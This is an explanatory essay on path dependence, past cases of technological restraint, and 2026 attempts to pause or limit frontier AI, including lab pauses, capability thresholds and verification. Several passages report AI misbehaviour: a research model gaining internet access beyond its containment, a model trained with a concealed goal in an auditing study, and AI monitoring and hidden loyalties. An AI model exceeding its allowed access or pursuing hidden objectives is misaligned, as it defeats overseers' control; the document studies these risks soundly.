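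We can't tell from six cases which of these conditions matters most. The Soviet programme had the weakest checks, but it was also the only military one, and military rivalry might have kept it going even with inspectors. Still, the comparison suggests why one successful switch is a poor guide to another. We can learn a good deal from Sweden about adopting a common standard, but very little about persuading a company to give up a highly profitable product.

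### Germany's air hub

A new path can become as hard to leave as the one it replaced. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) studies the unplanned move of Germany's main air hub from Berlin to Frankfurt. In 1937 Berlin handled 30.8% of Germany's air passengers and Frankfurt 9.5%. After the Second World War, West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany, and by 1988 it had 8.4% of West Germany's passengers while Frankfurt had 36.5%. Germany reunified in 1990, but by 2002 there was still no sign of the hub moving back.

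The explanation depends on the cost of building a hub, which nobody can recover if the hub moves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hub is worth 10 in Berlin and 9 in Frankfurt, and a new one costs 5 to build.

| | Value in Berlin | Value in Frankfurt | Gain from moving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 10 | 9 | None | Stays in Berlin |
| After division | 2 | 9 | 7, more than the cost of 5 | Moves to Frankfurt |
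| After reunification | 10 | 9 | 1, less than the cost of 5 | Stays in Frankfurt |

The hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt only because the shock was large enough to outweigh the cost of a new hub. After the move, that same cost kept the hub in Frankfurt, even when Berlin was again the slightly better site.

Redding and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt simply because Frankfurt had become the better location. In 2002 about 4.55 million passengers began their journeys within 50 kilometres of Frankfurt's airport, fewer than the 5.07 million around Berlin's. Frankfurt led because so many people changed planes there or travelled a long way to reach it, and they did so because it was already the hub. In all 15 other European countries in the study, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002, so such moves are rare without a shock.

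The cost of moving back also looks too high. An extra 2.5 million passengers a year would have a present value of about €0.86 billion, assuming a profit of €10 per passenger and a discount rate of 3%. Berlin was then planning new terminals costing around €2 billion that would have been at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt.

Big shocks don't always lead people to abandon an established path. Redding and colleagues cite research which found that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War returned to their earlier growth path within 20 years. The bombs destroyed buildings, but roads and property boundaries often survived, and people expected their neighbours to come back. By contrast, the division of Germany lasted over forty years, and in the 1980s fewer than one in ten West Germans expected to live to see it end, so airlines had good reason to invest elsewhere. They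 would not have had that reason if everybody had expected the division to be short, and the same may apply to a brief pause in AI training.

Before the war, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had about a tenth of German air traffic. Frankfurt probably pulled ahead because the US military chose it in 1948 as its European air terminal and then built a second runway there for the Berlin airlift. This fairly small decision could determine the hub's location for decades because it came just after Berlin, the old hub, had lost its advantage. Anyone who wants to redirect an industry may therefore achieve more by preparing for a crisis than by pushing steadily in normal times, though a crisis may never come.

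### Technologies people chose not to build

We can't use well-known reversals to estimate how often people succeed in holding back, because historians rarely write about failed attempts to do so or about machines that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that the neglect of unbuilt machines makes us too pessimistic, because people mostly remember the weapons that states raced to build, not the ones they dropped. He points out that states considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

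Some physical evidence also survives better than the rest. In *No True Scotland*, Maas recounts that the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning burned them down, and the stone buildings of other civilisations now look more typical of the ancient world than they were.

But a list of cases of restraint has its own bias, because its compiler went looking for them. Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases at one point and said that many still needed analysis. Nobody knows how many comparable technologies inventors and governments have seriously considered, so the list can't show how common restraint is. The 160 cases would be 16% of 1,000 technologies but less than 1% of 20,000.

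Some of the candidate cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to drivers' preference for petrol cars, which they saw as more masculine and better suited to touring. Poor batteries explain the decline at least as well, and if they were the cause, drivers weren't resisting anything. Maas acknowledges that states dropped some projects because they looked too expensive or unlikely to work, but he objects to assuming that this was always the reason.

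AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three:

- Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the experiments it would need.
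- Many countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that few companies build plants. In the United States, safety oversight has raised construction costs about tenfold.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by other means.

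These sums would have been a strong incentive only if someone could have collected them. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest doubt about its own cases. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so no company could have charged for most of that benefit, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. The real incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies expect to sell what they build, which makes restraint harder.

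Restraint can also reinforce itself, because increasing returns can keep a technology out of use as well as entrench it. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as engineers built more of them, until opposition and regulation slowed construction around 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn, plants stayed expensive, and fewer customers wanted them. Opponents of geoengineering likewise say that nobody has shown it to be safe, while helping to stop experiments that might show that it is. AI Impacts considers current nuclear safety policy a grave mistake that costs lives, so not all of these cases show good judgement.

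It is uncertain how far this would work for AI. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that regulation can prevent an innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading, because other countries can copy designs whose benefits they have already seen. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but they may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. AI Impacts also notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. A rule that stops nine builders out of ten would therefore be a success for nuclear power but might not prevent a catastrophe from AI.

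*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) collects cases of companies abandoning particular AI systems, drawn from databases of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. The paper examines why developers give up on systems and excludes those a company later brought back, so it can't show how often companies reverse such decisions. A company that drops a faulty product may also soon start on a more powerful one.

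Maas doesn't think the historical record makes restraint on AI likely. States and companies found it easier to drop a technology when it took many years of work to earn any money, when one institution controlled the project, or when the public disliked it. Developers of nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, had nothing to sell until the aircraft worked. AI developers can sell each new model while they work on the next, and if one company stops, several others can carry on.

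## Attempts to slow or redirect AI development

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models while its competitors carried on, and the US government kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. Both companies soon went back to building more capable AI. In the autumn, company heads, legislators and the secretary-general of the United Nations (UN) called for limits that would last longer and bind more than one company, but none had taken effect by early December.

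### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. In early August, OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's risk policy. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

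Some work had resumed by then, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tested the model's behaviour in smaller runs. Many experiments with Astra also had to wait for more secure computing environments, where safety research got the first places. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

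OpenAI's new AI safety monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers write, but OpenAI admitted that it could not yet write one as rigorous for AI.

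Work resumed on 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, it had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It released a new version of Astra the same month.

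OpenAI's two pauses show that a frontier company can halt much of its main work for a week or two, restart under stricter rules and stay in business. They are weak evidence that a company could stop for a year, because investors have little reason to move their money during an eleven-day pause. Both pauses also came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI needed to repair its containment whatever its rivals did, and it might not stop for a danger that no incident had revealed. The pauses changed how OpenAI trains its models but not what it is trying to build.

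### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. An executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

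The government could therefore take a model away from its users without a new law, even though the developer was one of the most valuable private companies in the world. It helped that Anthropic could switch off access, since customers reach its models over the internet. Officials could not have recalled an open-weight model, because every downloaded copy would have kept working. Withdrawing a finished model also doesn't prevent its developer from training the next one.

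The government could also use this power for political ends. In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. If officials don't publish their criteria, outsiders will struggle to tell a safety measure from political pressure, particularly when the company is in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was.

### A shared limit on capability

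In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing improvement in the best models. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day.

In a 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that preventing its creation would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

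Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

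The education technologist Stephen Downes was blunter. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the post, he called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, since a limit that rises only after a company has proved something can still hold the company back. But Downes is right if the company itself decides whether its proof is good enough.

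The companies would also need a way to measure capability. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

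loss = ln(perplexity), so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08

A lower score means a better model. Under Pachocki's plan, each company could promise not to go below a certain score until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, though companies rarely share such figures, and offered to work on common measures. He values loss as a research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

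A limit on perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the limit barred models from going below 6, a company could stop pretraining at 6.1 and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, which can make the model much better at writing code or breaking into computers without changing its pretraining score. Choosing the test text is also difficult. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and a rival's models would look less capable than they were if they had seen less code like it.

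Kaplan objected to using perplexity as the only measure, not to limits. He wrote that people must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The two companies therefore agree on much, but neither has accepted a numerical threshold at which it would have to stop.

Amodei had meanwhile published a second essay with five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei wants these principles to be a minimum, so that states could pass stricter laws and people harmed by AI could still sue its maker.

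### Bills and declarations

Legislators and diplomats have asked for stronger measures than the companies have, or at least more public ones. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

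If the list of precursors covers existing products, Congress would have to take them away from businesses and people who rely on them. A ban on something nobody has built yet has fewer opponents. But Congress would then have to define recursive self-improvement, which is hard when AI already writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research.

International efforts have had less legal force. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework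 with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

| Attempt | Legal force in early December 2026 | Who supports it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's joint limits | None | OpenAI, with Anthropic offering to work on measures | No company has yet accepted a specific limit |
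| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None unless Congress passes it | Sanders and Casar | It would bind only people and companies under US law |
| Paris Call | None, a voluntary declaration | France, Canada and four other countries, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Guterres's global framework | None, a request to governments | Guterres | There is no text to sign yet |

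The companies missing from the Paris Call matter more than the number of signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep every promise in it and still face competition from Google, Meta and the Chinese companies, which have made no such promises. The declaration may still be useful if companies get used to reporting incidents to one another, a habit they would need under a stricter agreement. The Montreal Protocol grew stricter over time, but unlike the declaration, it was a binding treaty from the start.

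### When two companies would slow down together

Suppose two companies each choose between racing and slowing down. Whether a joint limit would hold depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would slow down. The table shows invented payoffs to one company under two possible sets of priorities.

| What the companies do | Payoff if it mainly fears losing the race | Payoff if it mainly fears an accident |
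|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

A company that mainly fears losing will race whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the company gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, it gets 1 point by racing and 0 by slowing down. If both companies think this way, they both race and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

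A company that mainly fears an accident would slow down if its rival did, because its payoff would be 3 instead of 2. It would still race if its rival raced, because its payoff would be 1 instead of 0. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. Two such companies can both race for years, each waiting for the other, just as Swedes drove on the left only because everyone else did. They can then stop together once they trust each other.

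A company's public statements don't show whether it would keep to a joint slowdown or cheat. Both kinds of company would rather slow down together than race together, so both have reason to call for a slowdown. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because the company accepted delays while its rivals continued. But it had breaches to repair, which would have given either kind of company a reason to pause.

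Verification, meaning some way to check what a rival is doing, helps the two kinds of company differently. If both mainly fear an accident, it may be enough for each to see that the other has slowed down. If they mainly fear losing, seeing isn't enough, because each would still rather race. Cheating has to cost something. Suppose a cheat is discovered with probability *q*, and its rival then starts racing too, before the cheat has gained anything. The cheat expects:

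4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

In a simple example, a company gains 3 by keeping an agreement to slow AI development, 4 by cheating undetected, and 1 by cheating and being caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught is more than one in three, even without a court or fine. If the company also keeps a head start worth 1 after being caught, the chance must be more than one in two. If the head start is worth more than 2, the company is better off cheating even when it is certain to be caught, and only an outside penalty can prevent it. AI that speeds up AI research would make a head start more valuable, so an agreement that would work now might fail if companies wait to make it.

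AI companies have begun to give outsiders limited access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) whose staff will work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk staff have. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

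Secrecy limits how much an outside assessment can reassure a rival. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but a rival would have to take those conclusions on trust. That might be acceptable if both companies had the same inspectors, who could report whether each was keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how its models work, though a company outside the agreement would still be free to race.

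### The money against a slowdown

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies have incentives against slowing down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published in September, he describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell the week the company heads called for a slowdown. The government has a reason to hesitate as well, because one projection put spending on AI infrastructure at up to 2.5% of US GDP the next year, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably hurt the whole economy.

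Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, where people assume that if a technology can be invented, someone eventually will invent it. He thinks this is why they talk about pacing AI rather than pausing it indefinitely.

His argument explains well why a company that stops alone won't stay stopped. It is less convincing that nobody can slow the industry, since a law that binds every company would remove the fear of losing customers to a faster rival. Investors would still lose some expected profit and so have a reason to oppose the law, but they don't always win. British slave owners had more direct influence over Parliament than AI companies have over Congress, and Parliament still voted to abolish slavery.

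The companies have also accepted some setbacks. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing. Amodei describes a way to make caution an advantage in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. He also notes that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while setting this example, so rivals have a reason to copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

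Slowing AI development may matter a great deal even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence eventually, because engineers could use five more years to learn how to control it. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that companies will need powerful AI for defence, but that "racing forward at all costs" looks absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

People who doubt that American restraint would achieve anything usually cite China. Amodei replies that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills intended to do so. His answer depends on the size of the lead, which also matters to people who suspect the companies' motives.

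### Whether limits would protect the leaders

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies want a slowdown because competition is ruining them. Customers, he says, can easily switch suppliers. When Anthropic released a major update to Claude, many of OpenAI's best customers switched almost overnight, and makers of AI gadgets told him that they could replace their chatbot supplier with a click. He concludes that every company must keep paying for a better model before it has earned back the cost of the last one.

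The companies could agree not to compete, but that would break antitrust law. It would also leave the market to Chinese open-weight models, which Doctorow estimates are about four months behind the best American models. If the government believed that superintelligence was about to endanger everyone, it might permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out. Doctorow calls warnings of this danger "criti-hype", a term for critics repeating an industry's boasts and adding that they are bad.

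Dominant companies that ask to set common limits on their own products deserve suspicion, whatever their reasons. But a warning can be true even if those companies profit from it. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, for example, even though makers of CFC substitutes stood to gain from a ban.

A limit on frontier development protects the leading companies only if it also holds back their followers. If the leaders alone stopped for four months, they would lose their lead over the Chinese models. Whether a proposal protects the leaders therefore depends on how it treats developers below the limit. A rule that applies only to the most capable models mostly restrains the companies asking for it, while a licence for every developer, or a ban on open-weight models, would shelter them from competition.

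Rules also burden small companies more when compliance has a fixed cost. An audit that costs $50 million is 0.5% of a $10 billion training budget but half of a $100 million one. Monitoring that uses 20% of the computing power it covers is far less unfair to a small company. Without having to decide whether Altman and Amodei are sincere, legislators who worry about both accidents and monopoly could exempt small training runs, pay for the audits with a tax on large ones, and let competition authorities read any agreement between companies.

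In Pachocki's version of the companies' plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually. This looks less like a cartel than a joint promise does, so it may be easier to defend under antitrust law, but it is also easier to abandon.

### Keeping later change possible

Any rule strong enough to slow AI could itself become hard to remove. People have proposed several ways to keep restrictions and new government powers open to correction, but each could make some other outcome permanent.

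An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody renews it, which is why MacAskill wants new global arrangements to be explicitly temporary. But temporary rules are often extended. In 2001 the US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Governments agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years and extended it indefinitely in 1995. By the time a rule is due to expire, officials and companies have organised their work around it, and renewal may be the easiest choice.

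An expiry date can also cause an agreement to break down early. The two companies in the payoff table keep their agreement partly because each expects the other to respond to cheating by racing. If both know that the agreement ends on 31 December, that threat no longer deters cheating on 30 December, so each expects the other to cheat that day and has reason to cheat on the 29th. They may also spend the last months buying chips. Because companies race when no rule applies, an expiry date on a limit favours those that want to race, whereas an expiry date on an emergency power restrains the government. Lawmakers could reasonably set an expiry date for the power to withdraw models and require only a regular review of the limit itself.

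Amendment procedures let people change a rule without waiting for it to expire. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, if most rich countries and most poorer ones agree. The change then binds every country in the treaty. To add a new chemical, however, each country must ratify the change. A treaty on AI could likewise have a quick procedure for updating a measure such as perplexity and a slow one for changing the treaty's purpose.

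OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends adopting safeguards now and strengthening them as AI becomes more capable. Regulators should also be able to relax them, as American officials relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA once the early fears looked exaggerated. But if changes are too easy, the richest companies can lobby the limits away, and if every party has a veto, one of them can preserve a mistake indefinitely. In the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could cancel a whole session's laws, and neighbouring powers paid deputies to block reforms that might have saved the state.

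Dispersed control means that no company, official or government can decide alone. Altman and Brockman defend competition partly for this reason, writing in OpenAI's proposal that it "helps prevent a concentration of power", but competition also sustains the race. A middle course is to let companies compete but give several independent bodies a say over when to stop. Suppose there are five such bodies, judging independently, each with a 70% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm.

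| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping when the danger is real | Chance of stopping by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.001% |

If all five bodies must agree to stop development, it will nearly always continue. A rule that lets any one of them stop it would halt harmless projects so often that companies would ignore the rule or get it repealed. Requiring three of the five votes looks best here, though bodies that rely on the same data from the same company would tend to make the same mistakes. The rule for restarting matters just as much, because a temporary halt could last long after the danger had passed if all five must agree to resume.

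Audits for hidden loyalties address the risk that someone will train an AI to secretly serve them, perhaps in a coup. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. An audit from outside the company may therefore miss a hidden goal that an internal audit would catch. The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody was trying to interfere.

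These audits could also help to lock in a bad regime. A dictator with an automated army needs to know that it will obey, and he could use a reliable test for hidden loyalties to find out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count the ability to detect disloyal AI among the things that would make a permanent institution feasible. So auditors should check that military AI obeys the law and refuses to take part in a coup, not only that it is loyal to its owner. The auditors also need to answer to more than one branch of government.

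Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few people, watching what happens and widening access only if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did this internally in 2026 with a model that could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, which was easy because few people depended on the model. It then built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and restored limited use.

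Reversal gets harder at every later stage, so a hospital that holds drills without AI should also keep its previous system in working order. That costs money, and managers will want to stop once the AI has gone a few years without failing. Keeping a fallback also favours whichever system is kept. If the only safe fallback is last year's model from the same supplier, the hospital can undo an upgrade but has no practised way to leave the supplier.

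A staged release can also become harder to reverse as it proceeds. Each group of new users adapts its work to the system and may object to losing it, as GPT-4o's users did, so a company can pass every small test and still reach a point where withdrawing the system is politically impossible. Releasing a model's weights for download should come last, after the other stages have gone well, because it is the only stage the company cannot reverse.
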